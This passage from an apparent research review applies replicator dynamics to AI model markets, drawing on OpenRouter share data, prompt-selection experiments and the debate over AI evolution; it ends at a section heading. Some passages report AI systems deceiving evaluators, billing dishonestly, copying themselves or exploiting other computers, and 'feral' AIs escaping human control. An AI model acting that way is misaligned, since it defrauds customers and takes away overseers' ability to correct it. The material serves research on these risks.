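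A model version doesn't change after its release, so if its price also stays fixed, vᵢ′ is zero and its share shrinks at the market's average rate of improvement. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated this rate for OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every major developer. In their estimates, an extra standard deviation of capability on benchmark tests multiplies a version's share by about 15. The best capability on sale rises by about one standard deviation a year. These figures imply that a version with a small share declines at a rate of 2.78 a year, which leaves it with about 6 percent of its original share after twelve months.

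Most of the improvement comes from new versions, and the logit model no longer resembles the replicator equation when these enter the market. In the logit model, a new version that captures 10 percent of the market cuts every other share by a tenth, whereas under the replicator equation a variant with a share of zero stays at zero.

### Reputation and current payoffs

Payoffs from interactions between agents act as fitness only if they determine how fast each variant's appeal to customers changes. This would happen if customers judged each variant by its reputation, and if that reputation were the total payoff an agent of that variant had earned so far. If customers then chose among variants by a logit rule, deployment shares would follow the replicator equation exactly.

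This condition is demanding because customers would have to know how the agents' deals turned out and give old deals as much weight as recent ones. An average rating would not be enough, because it stops changing once a variant's payoffs are steady, while a running total keeps growing.

Suppose instead that only current payoffs count, so that a variant's appeal is β times what it earns against the present mix of opponents. If customers responded immediately, only one pair of mixes in the checking game would be consistent with both sides' choices, and the shares would stay there. But customers take time to move. Zhang and colleagues estimate that they close about 12 percent of the gap to their preferred choice each week. If this happens continuously, the log-odds of trust, u, follow

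u′ = κ[β(3y − 2) − u],

where y is the honest share of sellers' agents and κ is about 0.13 per week. The equation for honesty has the same form. Like mutation, the term −κu makes every path approach a single mixed state. Small swings around it halve about every five and a half weeks, however strongly customers respond to payoffs.

A reputation that fades by 12 percent a week leads to the same equation. So whether cycles last depends on how long customers remember. If a payoff advantage of 1 raised the log-odds by 1 per month and reputations took two years to halve, each swing in the checking game would be about 20 percent smaller than the one before.

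Fading reputations do less damage to norms. In the terms game with β = 3, populations near P settle with about 5 percent of B's agents still proposing Q.

### How quickly versions lose share

Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly sales for 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, largely from archived copies of OpenRouter's web pages. They call a version "frontier" if its capability at entry is in the top tenth of all versions on sale. They measure each version's decline in share from four weeks after entry, because customers need time to integrate a new model. From then on, the median frontier version lost half its share of all paid revenue in twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks and about 96 percent in a year. Price changes explain almost none of this decline, since list prices changed in only 3.5 percent of the weekly observations.

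The versions' revenue held up much better than their share. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than at the start. Much of the lost share reflects new spending on newer versions.

Existing users also replaced old versions. In a sample of 277 applications, frontier versions lost share within each application almost as fast as on the whole platform. Applications that relied on older versions grew slightly faster than the rest, so business moving between applications cannot explain the decline.

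The logit formula predicts how fast a version loses share in each kind of use. Its only inputs are customers' sensitivity to capability, the growth in capability and the version's own share, and no parameter is fitted to the measured declines. The table compares the formula's predictions for frontier versions with those declines. Sellers measure use in tokens, which are units of text.

| Use | Share of classified tokens | Effect of one standard deviation of capability on a version's share | Predicted half-life | Measured half-life |
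|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | × 21 | 12 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | × 8 | 17 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | × 9 | 18 weeks | 29 weeks |
| Translation | 1% | × 6 | 22 weeks | No decline |
| Trivia | 0.1% | × 2 | 63 weeks | 37 weeks |

Across all twelve uses in the study, the measured rate of decline averaged 0.96 times the predicted rate. When Zhang and colleagues estimated customers' sensitivity from data up to May 2025 and measured the decline of later versions, the ratio was 1.03. The formula is much less accurate for individual uses. In translation, customers were still adopting frontier versions during most of their first year, and versions more than a year old handled 12 percent of the tokens in 2026, compared with 0.2 percent in programming.

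In one check, incumbents' losses in the eight weeks after a release did not depend on how capable or successful the new version was, although a version that captures more of the market should take more from its competitors. Zhang and colleagues point out that about three comparable releases fall into each eight-week window, so their effects overlap. The evidence for the formula therefore comes from average rates over many releases.

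The estimates take into account capability, price, speed, how much text a model can read at once, whether it reasons before answering and whether its weights are open. They don't measure how well a model does when it interacts with another developer's agents. The data therefore support the claim that selection acts on capability, but they don't test the payoffs that drive the checking game.

### Which versions gain the lost share

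The first premise is that a developer's variants gain share only from each other. To see where frontier versions' lost share went, Zhang and colleagues used older versions with unchanged prices as a baseline. They assumed that the appeal of these older versions stayed constant, so any fall in their combined share showed how much the appeal of the whole market had grown. They then divided that growth among the versions that gained.

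For 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, newer versions from other developers took 84 percent of the lost share, and newer versions from the same developer took 14 percent. The estimate of the portion taken by other developers stays between 76 and 90 percent when the minimum age for versions in the comparison group is set between 12 and 45 weeks, but falls to 53 percent when the minimum is a year.

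These figures contradict the first premise for models that do the same work, and the one-pool model fits them better. They don't show whether it holds for agents on opposite sides of a market, because OpenRouter's categories don't distinguish buyers' agents from sellers'.

Plain logit choice also assumes that a new version takes the same proportion of every other version's share. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, found this assumption unrealistic. Over 27 weeks from August 2025, a price rise shifted demand about 15 times as strongly towards products in the same group (open-weight or proprietary) as towards products in the other group.

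A version of the logit model with groups allows for this. Let m be the average rate at which appeal changes across the market, and mg the average within version i's group. Then

sᵢ′ = sᵢ[(vᵢ′ − mg)/(1 − σ) + (mg − m)],

where σ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much more readily customers switch within a group. Each version now competes with the others in its group, while the groups compete with each other. Lisk's estimate of σ is 0.78, so an advantage over the version's own group counts about 4.5 times as much as the group's advantage over the market.

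If each developer's versions form a group instead, Zhang and colleagues estimate σ at only 0.21, which gives a factor of about 1.3. The developer's newer versions then take about 36 percent of the lost share, but rivals still take 79 percent. These figures add up to more than 100 percent because the older version's own appeal appears to rise in this model.

Individual releases vary more than these averages suggest. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025) that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet series took usage mainly from earlier Sonnet models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. By contrast, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without immediately taking much usage from other models.

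### Customers who switch slowly

OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, because a customer can change models by editing one line. Its customers mostly build applications, and coding agents are among the largest users. OpenRouter's data exclude companies with negotiated contracts and consumer products such as ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues expect such companies to switch more slowly, because they have to test each new model in their own systems. Consumer products probably change models at least as fast as OpenRouter's customers do, since the developer usually makes a new model the default at release.

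The platform also grew faster than the wider market. If its revenue had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, the median frontier version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent in a year instead of 8 percent.

Demirer and colleagues have direct data on more established firms, from customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of these firms that used more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of the firms with several models still gave over 90 percent of their use to one, which looks more like experimentation than a steady division of work. But the only widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so the data are weak evidence of how quickly firms move between developers.

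*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which only 11 percent of enterprise teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. It also cites a survey by another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, in which 81 percent of large companies were using or testing models from at least three families. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI.

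If the survey figures are right, enterprise customers fit the first premise better than OpenRouter's do, because they mostly upgrade to newer versions from the same developer. Yet developers' shares of enterprise spending changed greatly. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic's share rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent. Much of this shift probably came from new spending, since so few customers changed provider. Total enterprise spending on generative AI grew from $1.7 billion to $37 billion over the same period.

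Slow switching alone would not keep cycles from dying out. If customers respond only to current payoffs, halving the speed at which they switch halves the rate at which swings in deployment share die out, but it also doubles the length of each cycle. The swings therefore shrink by the same proportion per cycle as before.

Some OpenRouter users also stay with a model long after newer ones appear. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) grouped users by the month they started using a model. About 40 percent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it in the fifth month. Later groups left much faster. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that the early users had found the first model that could do a particular job and had built their systems around it.

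### Return or replacement

A cycle requires earlier variants, or at least earlier behaviours, to regain share. The data on individual models mostly show new ones replacing old ones. Demirer and colleagues report that the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60 percent of all use, up from about 30 percent in September, and that none of them existed in February. In programming, the lead passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to versions 4 and 4.5, and later to Grok Code Fast 1.

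A developer can regain the lead after losing it. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the developer with the highest weekly revenue changed eleven times in 116 weeks. Anthropic led in 106 of those weeks, so it must have lost the lead and regained it at least once. But it stayed ahead by releasing new versions while its old ones declined.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated a game that can produce regular alternation of this kind. Each month, two developers decide whether to pay for a new release or let their current version age. If a release costs 4 to 6 percent of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases about five or six months after its rival, and the lead changes two or three times a year. An observer who recorded only which developer led would see a cycle, even though no old version ever regained the lead.

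Among open models, the lead has passed through a longer sequence of developers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked which models other people adapt for their own purposes. Mistral's models accounted for 57 percent of new adaptations in December 2023, Meta's Llama for 44 percent in August 2024 and Alibaba's Qwen for 69 percent in February 2026. Neither Mistral nor Meta had regained the lead by then.

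Use on OpenRouter also moved away from Meta. Its share of tokens among the ten most used open models fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August, because none of its models was still in the top ten. Newcomers can rise just as fast. A model that Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2 percent of these tokens in January 2026.

Grouping models more broadly can make the same replacement look like a return to an earlier state. Demirer and colleagues found that open models had about 25 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 45 percent in August and 25 percent again in December. Different models produced the rise and the fall. A single rise and fall is also not enough to establish a cycle.

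The closest example of an old version returning involves two DeepSeek models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that activity in some groups of users of these models dropped at first, then rose again two or three months after the users had started. They interpret this as people coming back after trying alternatives, although their activity data don't show why users returned. These users did not restore DeepSeek's earlier share of open-model use, which fell during the second half of 2025. The study's lead authors all work for OpenRouter or Andreessen Horowitz, which have a commercial interest in the market.

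By retiring old versions, developers also limit how long those versions have to regain share. Zhang and colleagues examined retirement schedules for 141 model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The median version remained available for 16 months. Developers typically announced a version's retirement after 11 months, when it had about 2.5 percent of its peak share. Customers can't use a retired version with closed weights unless the developer restores it, but other companies can continue to run an open model.

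A version's lifetime is short even compared with one cycle. If one time unit is a month, a small cycle in the checking game takes nearly eight months. By then, a typical frontier version would have only about a tenth of its initial share. Honest or inflated billing would therefore usually have to pass from one version to the next to complete a cycle.

The market data cannot show whether any behaviour has moved deployment shares, because they record model names, capability, prices and use, but not whether an agent bills honestly or checks the bills it receives.

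## Whether deployed AI variants inherit, vary and multiply as the equation assumes

Market data show how customers move between versions, but not how those versions come about. The replicator equation assumes that every variant exists from the start and spreads only by exact copying, which is more than natural selection in general requires.

### Lewontin's conditions and what the equation adds

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection:

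- Variation: individuals differ.
- Heredity: offspring tend to resemble their parents.
- Differential propagation: some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that technologies, including AI, can also meet these conditions. For example, two selling agents may bill differently, each new copy bills as the original did, and customers may use one more than the other. Copying may not be necessary, though. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* argues that selection can change the make-up of a population whose members never reproduce.

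The replicator equation also assumes that copies behave exactly like the original, that no new variants appear, and that each population has so many independent copies that chance averages out. Software meets the first assumption better than living things do, because copies of a model are normally identical, but it often violates the other two.

An agent's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every task. Agents running the same model can have different prompts, and selection can act on those differences.

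### Selection on prompts alone

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up populations that meet Lewontin's conditions. Each population had 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents worked on the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. They started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer.

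One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other charged 1 unit for every token they wrote and nothing for mistakes. Agents with a negative balance went bankrupt, and the model wrote a replacement for each by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral control without payments, two randomly chosen agents per round were replaced by variations on randomly chosen prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

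| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The agents didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't have planned these results. In the market with fines, an agent makes a profit only if it answers more than 80 percent of the problems correctly. At the initial accuracy, it loses 215 units a round, which bankrupts it in about five rounds. In the other market, an agent must use fewer than 100 tokens per answer to make a profit. The average agent was still losing 60 units in the last round, so selection for brevity had probably not finished.

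Accuracy collapsed in the second market because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes, not because the market rewarded wrong answers. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82. Honest billing could likewise spread or disappear because it happens to accompany speed or low cost, even if the buyers' and sellers' interests had no effect on it.

Accuracy in the neutral condition rose about half as much as it did with fines, although the rise was not statistically significant. The model may therefore tend to improve prompts when it rewrites them. Final accuracy in both markets still differed significantly from final accuracy in the neutral condition. The higher token use in the market with fines did not differ significantly from token use in the neutral condition, so it may not result from selection.

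These agents never interact. Each agent's earnings depend only on its own answers and token use, not on the mix of other agents. The experiment therefore shows selection but can't show cycling.

### Successors by design

Developers don't wait for copying errors to produce a better version. They have some idea of what a change will do, and they test it before release. The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, separates the effect of redesign from that of selection. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a version for discrete generations:

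change in the average of z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ xₙ\*(zₙ′ − zₙ).

The variable z is 1 for versions that bill honestly and 0 for the others, so its average is the honest share. A version's use grows by a factor f, whose average across versions is f̄. After this growth, version n has share xₙ\*, and its successors have an average z of zₙ′. The covariance term measures selection, and the sum measures redesign. A step-by-step replicator equation contains only the covariance term.

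Suppose honest and inflating versions each start with half of all use. Over a quarter, use of the honest versions stays the same, while use of the inflating versions grows by 20 percent. Selection lowers the honest share from 50 to about 45 percent. If the developer then replaces a fifth of the inflating agents with honest ones, the honest share rises to about 56 percent. Someone who looked only at the totals would wrongly conclude that selection favors honest versions.

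Harris models AI systems that design their own successors as an endless branching tree in which no program ever reappears, so he doesn't expect the kind of steady state that random, reversible mutation produces. But a behaviour can reappear in a new program, which means design can produce a cycle without selection. If every honest biller's only successor billed dishonestly, and vice versa, the share of use billed honestly would alternate between 0 and 100 percent, however much honest billing earned.

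Fitness need not rise in this model, but Harris finds that it approaches the highest value in the tree if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. The model assumes that a program's fitness doesn't depend on which others are in use. In the checking game, however, the best way to bill depends on what buyers do, so there is no fixed maximum to approach.

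Design also speeds up change. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways a population can adapt to a new environment. Under selection alone, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at first. Populations avoid this delay when individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. If learning is effective enough, populations adapt faster still when individuals also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best.

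Under the replicator equation, a variant with a constant payoff advantage of 1 needs about 14 time units to grow from one in a million to half the population. A developer could instead give all its agents the same behaviour in the next release. The environment in Lo and Zhao's model doesn't react to such a change, but the other developer in the checking game would. If both developers adapted faster, each cycle would be shorter, but the cycling would continue.

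Lo and Zhao also show that if the search uses the wrong criterion, a more extensive search only leads to the wrong behaviour sooner. Developers' tests may likewise select for something other than market earnings. If the sellers' developer rejected every version that inflated bills, honest billing would persist even while inflating paid better. Honest billing would then look like a norm, but it would last only as long as the developer kept rejecting those versions.

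Design can affect the prediction most by changing the game. Agents with verifiable terms turned the checking game into one with a norm, but selection could not have produced them because their share started at zero. A later invention can also destroy the norm. Suppose new seller agents forge the verification record and earn 5 from buyers who trust them, while agents with a genuine record earn 4.5. If buyers get nothing from trusting a forger and do better by checking, no pair of variants is settled any more.

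Retiring a version has a less lasting effect. Withdrawing the last version that inflates bills interrupts the cycle, just as losing it by chance in a small market would, but doesn't create a norm.

### One release for every copy

A single update can make a million copies of a selling agent inflate their bills, even if each copy bills a different customer. The number of independent replicators is then closer to the number of versions than to the number of running copies. Zhang and colleagues' market data, for example, include only about nine versions per developer, which is too few for chance effects to average out.

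In the extreme case, each developer has one version in use and replaces it with the best reply to the other's. If the developers take turns doing this in the checking game, their agents follow the arrows of the preference graph from trust and honesty through the other three pairs and back. With three months between releases, the full cycle takes a year.

The behaviours still cycle, but the averages change. Each pair of behaviours now lasts equally long, so sellers' agents are honest half the time instead of two thirds. Buyers' average payoff is 1.75 instead of 2, while sellers' is still 2. So the result that average shares and payoffs equal their equilibrium values doesn't hold for updates of this kind.

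In the terms game, if the developers take turns releasing updates, the first release that responds to a mismatch establishes a norm. If both respond at the same time, the mismatch can continue indefinitely. Suppose A's agents propose P and B's propose Q. Each developer switches to the other's terms, so the agents still don't match, and their next releases reverse both switches. Whether fleet-wide updates lead to cycling or a norm therefore depends on the payoffs and, in the terms game, on the timing of releases.

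Customers can restore some independence by writing their own prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment shows that prompts alone can change agents' behaviour greatly. Where thousands of businesses write their own prompts and copy those that work, the market comes closer to the large population that the equation assumes. A change to the underlying model would still affect all their agents at once.

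### Distillation as copying between populations

In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. If the other model belongs to a rival, behaviour can pass between the two developers' populations even if no customer switches.

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, note that bacteria and other simple cells often exchange genes between lineages, which biologists call horizontal transfer, and that companies regularly combine ideas from their competitors' products. They expect such borrowing to be especially common in AI, where some developers publish their models. They argue that natural selection explains less as lineages mix more.

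The effect on the terms game depends on what the agents copy. Copying the terms themselves favours a norm. Suppose each developer's agents copy the other's behaviours at a rate d, regardless of payoff. If x and y are the shares of the two developers' agents that propose P, this adds d(y − x) to x′ and d(x − y) to y′. The two shares are equal at either norm, so both norms survive, and the dividing line between their basins doesn't move.

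Agents might instead copy a way of negotiating, such as always insisting on the terms that suit their own side. A norm then requires one developer's agents to insist and the other's to give way. With d = 0.05, about 3 percent of the insisting developer's agents give way, and about 5 percent of the other developer's agents insist. Once d exceeds one third, this difference disappears and two thirds of each developer's agents insist. Copying has then eliminated the norm, and more than half of all encounters fail.

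In the checking game, a seller's agent can learn from another developer's selling agents how to inflate bills, but a buyer's agent has no use for billing methods. Distillation can therefore join rival sellers into something like one population, while their conflict with buyers continues. It can also bring back a behaviour that one developer has dropped. This works like a steady inflow of lost variants, which makes swings shrink towards a mixed state.

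### The dispute over Darwinian selection

Researchers disagree on how much natural selection explains about AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AI agents meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: agents differ in design, new ones inherit features from earlier ones, and those that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves are more likely to replace people and other AIs. Hendrycks therefore expects competition between companies and between militaries to favour selfish AIs.

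Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet the conditions, but point out that the conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Flying has become safer as airlines have competed, because passengers and regulators punish accidents. As long as people decide which AIs to develop and release, Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect selfishness by default. They agree that AIs which had "gone feral", copying themselves and competing without supervision, would be dangerous. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with them and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and flattering.

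Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. They are more worried than Boudry and Friederich that AI will move from the first to the second. One reason, given in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's statement *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is that farmers bred animals for traits that didn't help them escape control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape.

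Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. Müller and colleagues had also objected that many users, hobbyists and competitors do the selecting when models are openly available. Boudry answers that dog breeds and medieval crops also came from countless uncoordinated decisions, and that varied criteria make it less likely that a single type will take over. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own code, coding tests chosen by people largely determine which agents have successors.

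Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders of complex AI can test only its behaviour, which may not reveal rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability, but say it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

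Two mathematical models suggest that domestication works only if people can recognise the traits they want. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), alignment with human interests reduces AI systems' reproduction, but people can compensate by restoring aligned systems after failures. If people identify these systems too inaccurately, selection favours systems with no alignment at all. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness, selection favours deception alongside real ability. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement.

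Pilgrim and colleagues count Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao among those who warn of uncontrolled AI evolution. Hendrycks's argument centres on selfishness, but Ramsey and Tao titled their 2026 article *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*.

The dispute is mainly about which traits will spread, but who does the selecting also affects whether their shares cycle. If customers can recognise inflated bills and reject the agents that send them, the rejection works like the heavy fine in the checking game and can produce a norm. If agents spread according to what they gain from each other, the replicator equation is a better guide. Boudry describes Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It has produced parasites, arms races and selection that depends on how common each type is.

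Boudry expects that if AIs went feral, they would enter a long arms race with their human and AI opponents, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. The arms race would count as cycling only if old methods of attack became effective again.

In practice it may be hard to tell which kind of selection is at work. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but argue that regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve.

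## What experiments with competing populations have found

Experiments can control who meets whom and the payoff from each encounter, neither of which is in the market data. Experiments with people have produced cycles, but those with language models have mostly used games or methods in which two-population cycling could not appear.

### Cycles in games between people

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013), groups of eight students played for three minutes at a time. Each student chose a mix of moves and continuously earned points against the group's average mix. Students could change their mix at any moment by clicking on a triangle whose colours showed what each mix was currently earning.

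In every version of the game, the equilibrium was a quarter rock, a quarter paper and half scissors. In the unstable version, a win earned 6 or 12 points more than a tie, depending on the moves, and a loss earned 30 or 60 points less. The stable version swapped the sizes of wins and losses. By Zeeman's test, a population that follows the replicator equation moves towards the edges in the unstable version and to the equilibrium in the stable one.

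When the software gradually moved each player's mix of moves towards the mix they had clicked on, groups typically completed ten to twelve cycles in three minutes. When the researchers reversed which move beat which, the cycles also reversed direction. The cycles were larger in the unstable version of the game, but no move came close to disappearing. In the stable version, they usually shrank from one period to the next but did not stop.

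Cycling also affected earnings. Players would earn 48 points at the equilibrium in either version. They averaged between 48.8 and 50.7 in the unstable version, depending on how they could adjust their choices, and 48 or slightly less in the stable version.

These results are stronger evidence for cycling than for the replicator equation. Cason and colleagues find that a rule of imprecise best replies fits the data better, because it produces a cycle of moderate size in the unstable version. That rule doesn't explain the lasting swings in the stable version unless players also adjust in large steps. Timing also mattered, since the stable version showed no consistent direction of rotation when everyone had to choose simultaneously, in twenty rounds of nine seconds each.

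Matching pennies is closer to the checking game because it has two roles. One player wants the choices to match, and the other wants them to differ. Xu, Wang and Wang (2012), in *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2 × 2 games*, reanalysed experiments by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura with twelve games of this type. The 864 participants formed 108 groups, each with four people in one role and four in the other. In each of 200 rounds, everyone played a randomly chosen opponent in the other role.

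Xu and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the square of possible shares. They counted each anticlockwise crossing as +1 and each clockwise crossing as −1. The equation predicts clockwise motion, and therefore a negative count. The average count over the 200 rounds was negative in all twelve games, ranging from −1.3 to −12, and differed significantly from zero in eleven. Neither the number of laps nor their average size changed significantly between the first and second hundred rounds.

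The payoffs also predicted which games would cycle faster. The speeds predicted by the replicator equation account for about 78 percent of the variation in observed speed between games. Those predicted by Maynard Smith's version, which divides by average payoff, account for about 80 percent.

The games form six pairs that help to distinguish the standard replicator equation from Maynard Smith's version. The second game in each pair gives players an extra amount that depends only on the opponent's choice. The standard equation predicts that this has no effect on the speed of cycling, while Maynard Smith's version predicts that cycles slow down by 4 to 18 percent. Three of the second games cycled more slowly than their partners and three cycled faster, with almost the same average speed. This slightly favours the standard equation, but the predicted differences are small compared with the variation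 between groups.

The steady size of the swings is weaker evidence for closed orbits than it seems. With only four people on each side, one person's change of mind moves a share by 25 percentage points. Chance disturbances of that size can sustain swings that would otherwise die out.

### Selection among language models' strategies

In 2025 Richard Willis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then simulated selection among them. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the study with four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two from Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into computer programs. Each model did this with three kinds of prompt: a direct request, a request disguised as a real-life situation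 such as a trade negotiation, and a request followed by self-criticism and revision.

Selection followed the Moran process, a standard model for small populations. Each step copies one agent, with higher-payoff agents more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaces another agent. The population had twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes, and a run ended when one attitude had taken over. Zúñiga Bolívar ran the process 500 times for each combination of model, prompt and starting conditions. In the noisy conditions, each action had a 10 percent chance of being reversed.

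| Aggressive agents at the start | Noise | Aggressive takeovers expected by chance | Aggressive takeovers across the twelve combinations of model and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | No | 33% | 2–27% |
| 4 of 12 | Yes | 33% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 | No | 67% | 12–65% |
| 8 of 12 | Yes | 67% | 52–77% |

When populations started balanced and there was no noise, cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of the twelve combinations, and neutral strategies narrowly led in the other two. Cooperative and neutral strategies often behaved almost identically towards each other, so which of them won was in large part luck. Aggression's highest win rate was 77 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that population started with an aggressive majority that would have won 67 percent of the time even if payoffs had no effect.

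Aggression did poorly without noise because, in all twelve combinations, aggressive strategies earned less against cooperative opponents than cooperative strategies did. A few aggressive agents would therefore lose ground in a cooperative population, as rare variants do at a stable norm. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma rewards defection, but these matches lasted 1,000 rounds, which gave cooperative strategies time to retaliate.

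Each run used strategies from only one model, so the study does not show what would happen if a Gemini agent competed with a GPT agent. Zúñiga Bolívar found large differences between providers, but these may partly reflect how well each model programmed its own strategies. The study cites evolutionary tournaments by Payne and Alloui-Cros across GPT, Gemini and Claude models, which also found Gemini more aggressive and OpenAI's models more cooperative. It also cites a later study by Willis and colleagues, with hundreds of agents, in which newer models made outcomes worse.

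### Replicator equations with measured payoffs

Two studies put payoffs from encounters between language models into the replicator equation. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents write programs to play for them. Each agent had access to its opponent's previous program. All the agents ran on Kimi K2, but each had one of three objectives: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to do so using deception where it helped.

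In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the replicator equation led to either a wholly cooperative or a wholly deceptive population, depending on the starting shares. In a grid game about collecting coins, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave copies of Gemma 3 12B a neutral, benevolent or deceptive persona. Pairs played 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, again with a 10 percent chance that an action would be reversed. In one condition, they could exchange a short message each round. To allow for sampling error, the researchers resampled the games 2,000 times and solved the equation for each resulting payoff table.

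Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86 percent of the payoff tables and an all-deceptive one in 26 percent. With messages, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70 percent, and deception died out. But in the payoff table that matches the results with messages, an all-benevolent population is worse off than an all-neutral one, because its agents earn 1.90 per round rather than 2.33. Benevolence still spreads because it earns slightly more than neutrality against every persona.

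Two populations with these payoffs would not cycle either, because the same persona is the best reply to all three. But the success of benevolence depends on the game. When four agents shared a resource that some of them had to maintain, one deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 per round with messages and 3.76 without. The benevolent agents couldn't exclude the deceiver from the resource they maintained.

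Both studies took a table of payoffs from the agents and used the replicator equation to calculate how the population would change. No population of agents evolved, so neither study tests whether selection among language models follows that equation.

### Conventions and prices

Other experiments let agents adapt during the interaction. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) rewarded pairs of language-model agents for choosing the same name. The populations settled on a shared name without central coordination, and a committed minority could replace it with another. Both results are expected in a matching game, where every shared name is a possible norm.

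Prices followed something closer to a cycle in an experiment by Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Two agents based on Gemini 3 Flash sold identical products for 300 periods. The cheaper seller won all the customers, and the maximum price was 0.36. One agent saw the full price history and set a single price each period, while the other saw only a summary of its own results and assigned probabilities to different prices.

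The agent with the full history repeatedly raised its price, and its rival followed with a slightly lower price. Occasionally the first agent dropped below its rival to win back customers, then returned to a high price. Customers paid about 0.26 on average. When the rival could also see the first agent's prices, both stayed near the ceiling, and the rival undercut the first agent by one step in a third of the last 100 periods.

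These price cycles show that two agents can keep returning to earlier behaviour, but not that selection causes it, because each side had one agent changing its own price rather than a population of variants competing for use. Each result also comes from a single run with the same model on both sides, so it doesn't show what happens between rival developers.

### A governance model that oscillates

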